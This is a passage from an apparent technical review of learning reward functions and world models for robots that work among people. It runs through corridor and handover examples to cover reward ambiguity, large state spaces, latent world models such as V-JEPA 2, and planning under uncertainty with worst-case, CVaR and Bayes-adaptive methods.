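A wrong transition model can cause much larger errors in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the transition model can leave it off by 0.5 or nearly 0.5, which they consider very large. Their proof uses pairs of reward functions that are equivalent under one transition model and very different under another.

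We can build such a pair for the corridor, with a robot that assumes p is 0.80 when it is really 0.81. The usual rewards are 10 for a clear pass and −20 for a blockage. Subtracting 200 from the first and adding 800 to the second gives −190 and +780. If p is 0.80, the average change is −0.80 × 200 + 0.20 × 800 = 0, so passing is still worth 4 and the robot cannot use the operator's choices to distinguish the two reward functions. If p is 0.81, the average change is −10. Passing is then worth 4.3 with the original rewards and −5.7 with the altered ones, so correcting p by 0.01 would reverse the plan of a robot that had learned the altered rewards. For a smaller error in p, larger changes to the rewards have the same effect.

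The theorem for a wrong discount factor is similar. In the lobby example, let h be 1,000 in the corridor. Shaping then adds 900 for entering and subtracts 1,000 for crossing. If the operator's γ is 0.90, the 1,000 is worth 900 from the lobby, and the two cancel exactly. If γ is 0.91, it is worth 910, and entering looks 10 worse. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary by much more than 0.01.

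Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous choice model, including the Boltzmann model, is safe against small errors in the observed policy. An operator who values passing at 0.02 more than waiting passes 50.5% of the time, while one who values it at 0.02 less passes 49.5% of the time. Distinguishing them reliably would take about 40,000 decisions, yet the distance between their reward functions is 1 because their preferences are opposite. But this distance doesn't reflect how strong the preferences are, and a robot that confused the two operators would lose only 0.02 per meeting in that corridor.

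Assuming that people never make mistakes does not help the robot estimate c. At p = 0.8, a perfectly rational operator passes every time for any c below 30, so she makes the same choice whether c is 5 or 25. In the standard example, the robot can estimate c only because the operator sometimes waits.

These theorems all concern the worst case, and no designer would accept a reward of 780 for a blockage. If the reward for a clear pass stays at 10, an error of 0.01 in p shifts the estimate of c by only about 1.5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still allowed. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong choice models led to large errors in the reward function and more accurate models led to smaller errors. The theorems are a good reason to distrust a very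 flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, fitted with an approximate transition model, but they are weaker evidence against a reward function with a few weights that the designers can check for plausibility.

### Measured transitions and anchor actions

If engineers can measure the transitions separately, they don't have to infer them from people's choices. Economists often combine such measurements with the assumption of rational expectations, which is that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is reasonable for an operator who has worked in the building for years, but less so for a new one.

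Even with the right transitions, the robot needs more information to determine the shaping term. An anchor action is one whose reward the designers already know in every state, usually doing nothing. Knowing these rewards leaves only one possible h. In the corridor, waiting has been the anchor. The operator's choices show that passing is worth 2 more than waiting, so if waiting is worth 2, passing is worth 4, and with p = 0.8, c is 20. If waiting is really worth 3 to her, c is 15, but the model fits her choices equally well with either value of c.

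Anchors are easier to justify when a person can walk away. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues set the reward to zero once a reader stops reading. But many robot tasks don't let people walk away, and people may rarely choose the option that would make a good anchor.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* offers a more flexible version. The designers specify the average reward over a reference mix of actions in each state, perhaps from records of how well usual practice works. Let μ be that mix and g(s) its known average reward. A program first estimates the person's policy π and then solves

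Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

The reward for each action is Q(s, a), minus the average of Q over μ in that state, plus g(s). In experiments, this method was more stable than an earlier one when people rarely took the anchor action or had many actions to choose from, but it still depends on g being right.

### Tasks with known rewards

In tennis, the reward seems obvious. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether professionals serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The state is the score, the action is the direction of the serve, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Rawat and Rust explain that with the reward known, and some restrictions on the form of the transition model, these choices can reveal how servers think each direction affects their chance of winning.

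If the players were in equilibrium, every serving strategy they might use would give the same chance of winning the game. Anderson and colleagues tested this and rejected it. They also calculated the best strategy for each server, and most elite servers would win significantly more often if they used it. If servers only want to win, mistaken beliefs could explain why they don't use it. But a player who also enjoys winning a point with a single unreturnable serve, or who wants to save energy, might choose a different strategy even with accurate beliefs. The method attributes the effect of any such preference to beliefs.

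Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to learn people's internal dynamics. Schwarzer and colleagues also use such tasks, but they don't model how people decide. They train a neural network on recordings of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict the reward of any state directly from recordings. They prove that with enough data its predictions are as good as the behaviour allows, and in simulated robot tasks it worked even with very poor demonstrations. The method depends on people behaving the same way during training and use, so a network trained on staff might predict visitors' rewards wrongly.

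This approach also cannot recover information the behaviour does not contain. Suppose half of the training operators who passed 88% of the time had a c of 10 and expected p to be 0.7, and the other half had a c of 50 and expected p to be 0.9. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict a c of 30 for all of them, which would be wrong for every operator.

### Watching the same person in different places

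Observing a person in more than one environment can remove the shaping ambiguity without an anchor. The person's behavior in each environment is compatible with a family of reward functions, and the true reward function must belong to every family. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different transitions are enough to recover the reward function up to a constant.

In the corridor, suppose the robot does not know how much the operator values waiting. She passes 88% of the time where p is 0.8 and 27% of the time where p is 0.7. Her log-odds of passing are 2 and −1. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown value of waiting and leaves

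2 − (−1) = (10 + c)(0.8 − 0.7)

so c is 20, and waiting must be worth 2.

The corridors must differ enough in p for the data to give a precise estimate of c. With 100 decisions in each corridor, the standard error of c is about 4, but it would be about 40 if the second corridor had a p of 0.79. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows both yielding rates and minds a blockage equally in both corridors. She probably doesn't mind them equally if one corridor leads to an operating theatre.

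Since demonstrations take up people's time, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method for this. They measure how much an environment can reveal by how sensitive the best policy there is to small changes in the reward weights. For c in the corridor, with the other rewards known and a passing rate of π, this sensitivity is

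(1 − p)² π(1 − π)

With c = 20, the information from one decision is 0.0042 where p is 0.8 and 0.0177 where p is 0.7. A decision in the second corridor is about four times as informative because blockages are more likely there and the operator's choice is less predictable. Where p is 0.6, the figure drops to 0.0028 because she hardly ever passes.

The most informative environment depends on the unknown reward function. For example, the most informative corridor has a p of about 0.72 if c is 20 and about 0.86 if c is 50. The method therefore cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate, then repeatedly requests demonstrations in the environments where they should add the most information.

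Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with the learned rewards falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments are available. In other environments, some error may remain no matter how much data the robot collects. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn equally transferable rewards.

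The guarantees require the reward function to be linear in known features, the transitions to be known in every environment, and the expert to follow the entropy-regularised policy with a known β. Villin and colleagues extend their results to experts who depart from that policy, with an additional error that grows with the departure. For a corridor robot, the harder requirement to meet may be known transitions, since both the engineers and the operator must know how often people yield in each corridor.

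### A check before trusting a joint estimate

When engineers estimate the rewards and transitions together from demonstrations, the program usually reports a single pair. They can find out whether other pairs would lead to a different plan:

1. Fix p at several values that the recorded outcomes allow, and fit c again for each one.
2. Repeat this with other plausible values of β and, in longer tasks, γ.
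3. Keep every combination that fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the best one.
4. Compute the robot's plan with each of the remaining reward functions in the places where it will work, using transitions measured there.

The ambiguity matters for a job only if the possible rewards lead to different plans. In that case, the engineers need either more information that can separate the remaining explanations or a planner that allows for all the possible rewards.

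The outcomes of the operator's 88 passes leave p between about 0.72 and 0.88, so if she knows the real p and β is 1, c is between about 11 and 40. For any c in that range, the robot should pass in a corridor where people yield 90% of the time and wait in one where they yield 60% of the time. At 75%, the plan depends on c. To narrow the range, the engineers could then observe more passes in the operator's corridor or ask her to compare finished recordings, since they can interpret her comparisons without knowing p.

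## Coping with many dimensions and little data

Refitting c for every plausible p and β is quick in the corridor, because the robot has only one decision to make. An arm that hands tools to someone has far more states, so its engineers need more data to fit the model and more computation to plan in it. If they also want to learn a reward function, they need enough computation to plan again and again.

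### Counting the states

Suppose an arm has seven joints, and the state records the position and velocity of each. Dividing each of these 14 variables into ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. For each action, a full transition table has an entry for every pair of states, or 10²⁸ entries. Adding six variables for a person, such as the position and velocity of one hand in three dimensions, multiplies the number of states by a million and brings the table to 10⁴⁰ entries per action. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

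Most of the entries are zero, since a joint can't jump across its range in a tenth of a second. If each action could lead to only ten next states, the arm's table would shrink to 10¹⁵ entries per action. Even then, a robot that recorded ten transitions a second and never repeated a state would need over 300,000 years to visit all 10¹⁴ states once.

The second problem is planning time. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of Bellman's equation through all the states takes on the order of |A||S|² operations. For the arm alone, a supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 300 years per action for each sweep. If each action could lead to only ten next states, it would need a thousandth of a second per action. Adding the person raises this to 17 minutes, and a planner may need hundreds of sweeps.

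A cleverer algorithm cannot remove the problem in general. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis for problems with d_s continuous state variables and d_c continuous action variables. To calculate V to within ε, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

(1 / [(1 − γ)ε])^(2d_s + d_c)

If the arm has 14 state variables and seven action variables, the exponent is 35, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 34 billion. Adding the person's six variables raises the exponent to 47 and the factor to about 140 trillion. This bound is for the worst case, and problems with special structure can be much easier. Every practical remedy assumes some kind of structure.

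Hidden goals make planning harder still, because the robot must plan over beliefs. If a person has five possible goals and the robot rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, it can hold 1,001 different beliefs in each physical state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even over a limited number of steps, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every case efficiently.

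The third difficulty is that reward learning has to plan afresh for each candidate reward function. If one plan takes 460 sweeps and the program updates the weights 200 times, it needs 92,000 sweeps, and fitting the transitions jointly adds more for every parameter. Reward learning can still work on a very large scale if the transitions are simple, as they are on a road map, where it is already known where each road leads. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16–24%.

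### Why people make it harder

A simulator can produce millions of transitions overnight, but a robot has to wait for people to come along. If the corridor robot meets 50 people a day, it would need four years to collect the 73,777 observations that Zheng and colleagues' bound requires for a single state and action. Some data is also risky to collect, because learning how people react to an arm swinging past them at full speed requires someone to stand next to it.

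People also differ, so repeated meetings with the same few people add less information than the same number of meetings with different people. If each person either always yields or never does, 1,000 meetings with ten people give no more information about how often people in general yield than one meeting with each of the ten. And people get used to a robot, or learn to exploit its caution, so records from its first month may not show how people will behave in its third.

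### Factored models and chosen features

The simplest remedy is to make many states share the same parameters. Herman and colleagues, for example, used one movement model for every forest cell. A neural network also shares parameters across states, but less transparently, since what it learns in one state changes its predictions in similar ones. Sharing reduces the data needed, but states the network treats as similar may differ in ways that matter.

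Parameter sharing can help with planning too. Rawat and Rust describe approximating V with a function that has a modest number of parameters, chosen to come as close as possible to satisfying Bellman's equation at a sample of states. The error in V is then at most the largest error in the equation divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the equation could mean an error of 10 in V, as much as a clear pass is worth in the corridor. Overestimating V by 10 in every state would not change the plan, but overestimating it in only some states could.

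A factored model splits the state into parts, each with its own transition model. For a human, a robot and a task or environment, this gives

T(s′ | s, a) = T_H(s′_H | s, a) × T_R(s′_R | s, a) × T_E(s′_E | s, a)

The saving is large when each part of the state depends on little else. *Effective Information Sharing for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Unhelkar, 2020) describes a handover task with 16 positions for the person, about 4,000 states for the robot and about 30 for the progress of the task. These combine into about 2 million states, so a full transition table would have about 4 trillion entries for each pair of human and robot actions. If each part depended only on its own previous value and the actions, three tables with about 16 million entries in total would replace it. But the planner still has to deal with 2 million states, because the robot's best action depends on all three parts.

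These numbers are also low because a designer chose the features. Sixteen positions can show which cabinet someone is walking towards, but not whether they are leaning away from the arm.

### ADACORL

Unhelkar built ADACORL (Adaptive Collaboration with Reduced Labeling) for tasks of this size. The developer specifies the task's rules, its reward function and how the robot moves. The program then learns a model of the person, in which their actions depend on their position and a hidden goal. It learns from recorded movements, goal labels for a few of the recordings and general facts supplied by the developer, such as which goals cannot follow each other and the minimum time an activity takes. Finally, it combines the developer's model of the task with the learned model of the person into a POMDP by averaging over the person's likely actions.

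The person's hidden goal can take five values, which raises the number of states from 2 million to about 10 million. ADACORL's planner, a variant of the R-DESPOT algorithm, samples possible futures from the robot's current belief and searches the most promising ones, rather than finding the best action for every belief in advance. To guide this search, it first solves an easier problem in which the robot can see the person's goal. It has 0.3 seconds to plan the next action while the robot carries out the current one.

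In the main test, nine people made sandwiches while a robot arm tried to hand them missing ingredients. Everyone worked with three versions of the robot, which used the same planner but different human models. The developer wrote one model by hand, and the program learned the other two from 12 recordings of three other people. It learned one of these using labels for all the recordings, and the other using labels for a quarter of them plus the general facts.

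| Human model | Handovers completed, out of 3 | Median agreement that "the robot and I worked well as a team", out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 2.2 | 3 |
| Learned from full labels | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learned from a quarter of the labels and general facts | 2.9 | 6 |

The robot completed significantly more handovers with the third model than with either of the others. The handwritten model had done best in a simulated version of the task, but there Unhelkar had based it on the rules that generated the simulated person's behaviour. Participants rated the robot with the fully labelled model as slightly safer, probably because it often waited in the wrong place, far from them.

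The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only nine participants. It shows that a robot can plan quickly in a problem with millions of states and still work well with people, but it did not compare the planner with others. The human model also uses only a person's own position and goal to predict where they will go, so it could not represent someone stepping aside to let the robot pass. Unhelkar's framework allows the robot's actions to influence the person, but the developer would then have to specify more of the transition model.

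### Keeping the physics that engineers already know

If engineers supply the arm's dynamics, the robot only has to learn about the person. This reduces the earlier count from 10²⁰ states for the hand and arm together to a million for the hand alone. A full table for the hand would still have 10¹² entries per action, so the engineers also need chosen features or a neural network.

*EMPIRIC* (2026) applies the same idea to objects. The robot starts with a standard physics engine and learns only the mechanisms it lacks. In a task with a fan, for example, the robot added a directional force and left gravity and contact to the engine, so the model still worked when the objects were in new places. With such additions, the robot succeeded in 25 of 25 attempts, as did a planner that had the true dynamics. *EMPIRIC* used five simulated tabletop tasks and one real robot.

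The benefit of building known physics into a model depends on correctly separating what is known from what must be learned. When a person and a robot carry something together, the person's grip changes how the robot's arm moves, so a model of the arm alone will be wrong. Known physics also does not reduce the number of states the planner has to consider.

### A latent world model, step by step

A robot that sees through a camera cannot use a table, and its designers may not know which features to choose. A latent world model learns its own features. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that list will change after each action. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes such a model, trained mostly on ordinary video.

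The encoder E turns an image x into a latent state z = E(x). To train it, the researchers hid parts of video clips and had a second network predict the latent values of the hidden parts from the visible ones. This prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same latent state, so to prevent that, a slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the target values. The training set had over a million hours of video, with no record of anyone's actions.

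The latent state contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000, which is more than the roughly 197,000 colour values in the image, so the encoder does not make the state smaller. It helps because the model can ignore details that nobody could predict, whereas a model that generates future images has to predict every blade of grass.

The latent transition model P came next. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained P on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. Each action a consists of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. Given the gripper's state g, the latent state and the action, P predicts the next latent state. Training minimises

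(1/15) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁ + ‖P(a₁, a₂; g₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁

where ẑ is the prediction and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The first term measures errors one step ahead. In the second, P has to predict a second step from its own first prediction, which makes it less likely that errors will build up.

Many latent world models also have a reward predictor, a network trained on recorded rewards to estimate r(z, a). The planner adds up these estimates along each imagined path. Assran and colleagues had no reward data, so they gave the robot a picture of the goal. The planner then minimizes the distance between the predicted latent state and that of the picture.

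To choose an action, the planner samples 800 candidate plans, predicts where each would lead and keeps those with the lowest cost. It then samples 800 new plans that resemble them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

A goal picture is a poor substitute for a reward function when people are present. If the picture shows an empty corridor, anyone in view counts as a mismatch, and the planner might favour actions that make them leave. The picture also can't represent how much people dislike being startled.

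The distance to a goal can mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, even when nobody is around. When someone is, a corridor robot may have to back into an alcove to let them through, but every step back makes the image less like the goal. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a planner can stay still forever even if its predictions are perfect. In four simulated tasks, the planner reached distant goals 9% of the time. With the same world model, it succeeded 60% of the time when the researchers gave it a nearby target from a recorded route instead of the final goal.

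### Results on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested their model on Franka arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on over a million robot trajectories to imitate recorded actions. The table gives success rates from 20 attempts per task.

| Task | Latent world model | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
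| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup it is holding | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box it is holding | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For picking and placing, the robot had two extra pictures of intermediate steps and switched between them on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

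Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, a video-generation model that failed every pick-and-place attempt. A 16-second delay is acceptable when the robot is handling a cup that stays still, but a person walking at 1.3 metres a second would cover about 20 metres in that time. In the 0.3 seconds ADACORL takes, the same person would cover about 0.4 metres.

In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) replace the goal picture with a written instruction. Their model predicts the future in the latent space of an existing network that matches videos to descriptions, so the planner can choose the action whose predicted result best fits the instruction. They trained the model on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, and on simulated data. On a real robot arm, it completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place steps, compared with 52 for a system that used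 a large commercial model to interpret the instructions. That difference could easily be due to chance.

In that test, however, separate software had worked out how to grasp and move each object, and the world model only had to choose among the resulting motions. In a pushing test where the planner had to search for a precise movement itself, it moved the right cube without disturbing anything else 51% of the time.

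World-action models predict future images and generate the robot's actions in a single system. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) explains that this lets them learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than recordings that include a robot's actions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) surveys systems that use first-person video of people to learn how scenes change, and robot data to learn which actions the robot can carry out.

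Pretraining on video can be essential. *SWAM* (2026) compares versions of a world-action model pretrained on up to about 90,000 hours of video by testing them on real-robot tasks such as stacking cups and folding a towel. The version with no video pretraining never succeeded at any task. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) instead checks its simulation findings by predicting the actions in held-out recordings of real robots, which doesn't show whether a robot acting on those predictions would succeed.

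Engineers who use a pretrained model give up much of their control over what it has learned. For instance, robot recordings often show successful attempts, so a model trained on them may come to expect success. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), most of the people judging the predicted videos thought that 8 of 15 failing actions had succeeded. Such errors could easily lead to model exploitation, where a planner chooses actions that succeed only in the model's predictions.

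### Have people been in the loop?

The real-robot tests of these pretrained models involved objects but no people the robot had to plan around. The closest result on predicting people comes from a separate test, in which Assran and colleagues used their video encoder to predict what someone in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time, averaged over the types of action, compared with 28% for the best earlier method. But the people in those recordings were cooking without a robot, so the result doesn't show whether the model could predict how people would react to one.

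Such tests are rare even among models designed to predict people. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, examined 113 works on predicting other people or agents, along with some general world models. Only nine had a main evaluation that measured how a real person responded to an action the system or the experimenters had chosen, and only two of those compared the response with a forecast. One predicted what learners would do next in an educational game, and the other how far people would trust a robot after seeing it succeed or fail. Jiang and Wang say their search was incomplete, so there may be others.

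A corridor robot could run a similar test with little effort. At each meeting, it would record its forecasts of whether the person will yield if it edges forward and if it holds back, then choose one of the two actions at random. Jiang and Wang recommend scoring the forecasts against two simpler ones, one that ignores the robot's action and one that uses only the average response to each action. A model that beats both has learned something about how this person's response depends on what the robot does. It may still not improve the plan, as in the educational game, where better forecasts coincided with a teaching policy that earned less reward.

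Researchers have tested smaller systems with people more directly. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a robot that used speech and gestures to help 12 adults find objects hidden around a room. It succeeded in 96% of 75 trials. The learned policy caused only 15% of the robot's unsuitable responses, and most of the rest began with misheard speech, misread gestures or something the person did.

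## Planning with models that may be wrong

A robot usually has to start work before it has enough data to be sure of its models. Suppose the corridor robot moves to a new building. Its engineers know some buildings where people yield with probability p = 0.9 and others where p = 0.5, and they think the new building is equally likely to be either kind. With c = 20, passing is worth 7 on average if p is 0.9 and −5 if p is 0.5, while waiting is always worth 2.

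Let b(m) be the probability that model m is correct, and let V_m(π) be the expected total reward of policy π if it is. Planners differ in how they combine the values V_m(π) into a single number to maximise, and in whether they let π depend on what the robot learns as it acts.

### Best estimates and averages

The simplest planner picks one estimate of the model and maximises V_m(π) as if that estimate were exact. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence. Here the average p is 0.7, so passing is worth 1 and the robot waits. For a single meeting, this gives the same plan as averaging the reward over both models, because the reward is linear in p.

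A planner that uses the most likely model instead of the average can take too much risk. Suppose the probability that p = 0.9 rises to 0.55. The expected value of passing is 7 under that more likely model but 1.6 averaged over both models, so the robot should still wait.

Averaging is also better when the robot has to prepare for several things a person might do. Suppose a robot is helping to carry a table, and its partner will take the left route with probability 0.6 and the right route with probability 0.4. One arm posture has a penalty of 5 on the left route and 20 on the right, and another has a penalty of 8 on either. The first posture is better for the more likely route, but its average penalty is 11, so the robot should choose the second.

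Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, use this kind of average. They assume that a person picks the route with the lowest subjective cost, which is

D^α + 10 exp(−(−ln S)^γ)

where D is the length of the route and S is its collision risk. The parameters α and γ describe how the person perceives distance and risk. The robot doesn't know them, so it treats every value in a plausible range as equally likely. The probability of a route is then the share of parameter values for which it is the cheapest.

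Twenty people looked at pictures of four environments and said how likely they would be to take each of four routes. Mahmud and colleagues used three environments to set the weight of 10 and the fourth to test the model. The model predicted 4%, 18%, 46% and 32% for the routes there, and the participants' averages were 8%, 15%, 41% and 36%.

In simulation, choosing the arm posture with the lowest average cost over the possible routes reduced the control cost in all 16 comparisons, by 1% to 41%. The baseline robot did not adjust its posture, so the comparisons don't show how much of the reduction came from averaging.

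The robot also led until its estimate of the person's annoyance passed a limit, and then followed. This lowered the team's cost compared with always following the person. But the cost was the robot's own measure of distance and risk, so the reduction partly reflects the team following the robot's plan. Mahmud and colleagues set out to test their method against a robot that always leads, but they report results only against one that always follows.

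Their robot recalculates the route probabilities as the team moves, but it doesn't use the person's movements to narrow the range of α and γ. A planner that ignores future learning can be too cautious over a longer period. The corridor robot that acts on an average p of 0.7 never passes, so it never learns whether p is 0.9.

### Penalising what the robot does not know

A planner that relies on its best estimate can also choose actions for which that estimate is unreliable. For example, the ensemble of five networks predicted p as about 0.80 at the robot's usual speed and 0.70 at twice that speed, but the networks disagreed much more about the faster approach. If a fast pass earns 15 instead of 10, its expected reward is 4.5, compared with 4 for a normal pass. The planner therefore chooses the fast pass, although its estimate for that pass could easily be wrong.

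A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) − κ u(s, a)

where u measures how unsure the model is about action a in state s, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is the standard deviation of the expected reward across the networks, it is about 7.5 for the fast pass and 0.4 for the normal one. With κ = 0.1, their scores become 3.8 and 4.0, and the robot passes at its usual speed.

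This penalty is a sensible precaution when the robot has to plan from a fixed set of recordings. It is too cautious when the robot could safely collect more data, because it steers the robot away from the situations it needs to learn about. The penalty can also be too small, since networks trained on the same recordings may make similar wrong predictions, which makes u small.

The choice of κ has no obvious basis either. A penalty proportional to the standard deviation applies equally to good and bad surprises, so the robot will avoid an unfamiliar action that might be much better than expected as well as one that might be much worse.

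### Guarding against the worst model

A worst-case planner looks at a set of possible models and maximises

min over m of V_m(π)

In the new building, the worst case for passing is −5, so the robot waits. Planning for the worst case doesn't require probabilities for the models, but the result depends heavily on which models the engineers include.

Suppose the engineers use a 95% range for p and people yield four times in five. After 10 meetings, the range starts at about 0.48, and the worst-case value of passing is −5.6. After 100 meetings, the range starts at about 0.71 and the worst-case value rises to 1.3, but the robot still waits. After 1,000 meetings, the range starts at about 0.77 and the robot finally passes. By then, it has lost an average of 2 per meeting by waiting. If the engineers instead leave out a model that turns out to be correct, the plan does not protect against it.

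In physical assistance, guarding against every possible movement can stop a robot altogether. A robot pulling a sleeve up someone's arm has to stay within a few centimetres of the arm, and it can't be sure where the arm will go. Li (2025), in *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human*, deals with this by changing what counts as safe. His planner learns how the person's hand moves and predicts an ellipsoid that should contain its position at each step, and another for its velocity. For every position and velocity in the ellipsoids, the robot must either avoid contact or keep the force of any impact low. The second condition is

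(1 + e) |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H) ≤ Ω

where v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the hand, m_R and m_H are their masses, and Ω is the largest impact the designers permit. The number e is 0 if the two don't rebound and 1 if they rebound perfectly.

For example, if the masses are 5 and 1.25 kilograms and there is no rebound, the left side equals the relative speed in metres per second. If Ω is 0.3 and the hand might be moving at up to 0.2 metres per second in any direction, the robot can touch the person as long as it moves at no more than 0.1 metres per second.

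Every plan must also end with the robot standing still. If the planner can't find a new safe plan at the next step, the robot continues with the old one and then stops.

Li reports that this reduced the time for the dressing task by 78% compared with avoiding all contact. The new planner was much more efficient with tighter sleeves, which required the robot to stay within 8 or 8.5 centimetres of the arm, but the two planners performed similarly when the limit was 9 centimetres. The safety guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The person's movements have to be smooth, and an emergency stop must always keep them safe. For dressing, Li also assumes that the shoulder stays still and the arm doesn't bend.

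A worst-case plan also needs a set of positions that includes the person's actual position. In separate work on the same task, Li estimated the position of an elbow hidden by the sleeve and drew a box around the estimate. In tests on 40 recorded movements, the box contained the elbow 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the arm's starting position. A standard particle filter produced smaller boxes, but they contained the elbow only 62% to 73% of the time. A planner using the smaller boxes would have had more room to move, but the elbow would often have been outside the region it protected.

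### When the reward is ambiguous

The same approach works when several reward functions fit the data equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of these arbitrarily and treat it as correct. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit. For planning, the loss is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the robot's policy obtains.

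Minimising the largest loss can be less cautious than maximising the lowest reward. Suppose p is 0.8 and the robot knows only that c lies between 11 and 40. Passing is worth 5.8 if c is 11 and 0 if c is 40. A robot that maximises the lowest reward will wait, because waiting is worth 2 and passing could be worth 0. But waiting could lose 3.8 compared with the best choice, while passing could lose only 2, so a robot that follows Lazzati and Metelli's principle passes.

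The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much more someone values one policy than another, which is a narrower problem than planning. It finds the largest difference in value, M, and the smallest, m, among the reward functions that fit the person's feedback. It then reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as its estimate and (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error.

In a small simulated example, a person named Alice attached values to three objects on a road and gave Rob-ReL a total of six demonstrations and comparisons. Given this feedback, the difference in value between two policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reported 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice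 prefers, and engineers who see the range can tell that they need to ask her more questions.

If the robot has probabilities for the possible reward functions, it can limit the damage in unlikely cases without planning only for the worst case. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average value over the worst fraction α of the possibilities. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

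Suppose p is 0.8 and the robot thinks c is 10 with probability 0.6, 20 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.1. Passing is worth 6, 4 and −2 in the three cases:

| Objective | Value of passing | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 4.6 | Pass |
| Average over the worst 40% | 2.5 | Pass |
| Average over the worst 20% | 1 | Wait |
| Worst case | −2 | Wait |

The robot passes if α is above 0.3. In 2020, Brown, Niekum and Petrik proposed a planner that maximises a weighted sum of the average reward and the CVaR, so designers can choose how much average reward to give up for protection against the worst cases.

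Designers need to decide which kind of bad outcome to limit. The CVaR calculation in the table limits the harm from a wrong belief about c. If they applied CVaR to the outcomes of individual meetings instead, the worst 20% of passes would all be blockages, and the robot would wait even if it knew that c was 20. The robot can also take too much risk under CVaR if its probabilities are wrong. If it gives c = 50 a probability of 0.01 when 0.1 would be reasonable, even the worst 20% looks acceptable.

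### Passing in order to learn

All these planners make the robot wait at the first meeting in the new building. A Bayes-adaptive planner may have it pass instead, because the planner includes the value of what the robot would learn by passing. It maximises the average Σₘ b(m) V_m(π), but lets the policy π depend on everything the robot has observed so far.

If the robot passes and the person yields, Bayes' rule raises the probability that p is 0.9 from 0.5 to

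0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

Further meetings change the belief in the same way:

| What the robot has seen | Probability that p is 0.9 | Chance that the next person yields | Value of the next pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| One person yielded | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.71 |
| One person refused | 0.17 | 0.57 | −3.00 |
| Two people yielded | 0.76 | 0.81 | 4.17 |
| One yielded, then one refused | 0.26 | 0.61 | −1.82 |

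With two meetings, waiting both times earns 4. If the robot passes at the first, it earns 1 on average. It then passes again if the person yielded and waits otherwise, for a total of

1 + 0.7 × 2.71 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.5

The robot should therefore wait. With three meetings, it has more opportunity to use what it learns. If the first person yields, it should pass again, and the last two meetings are worth 2.71 + 0.76 × 4.17 + 0.24 × 2, or about 6.36. If the first person refuses, it should wait twice and earn 4. The total is

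1 + 0.7 × 6.36 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.65

Waiting three times earns only 6, so the robot should now pass at the first meeting. The first pass earns 1 less than waiting, but what the robot learns from it adds 1.65 to later rewards.

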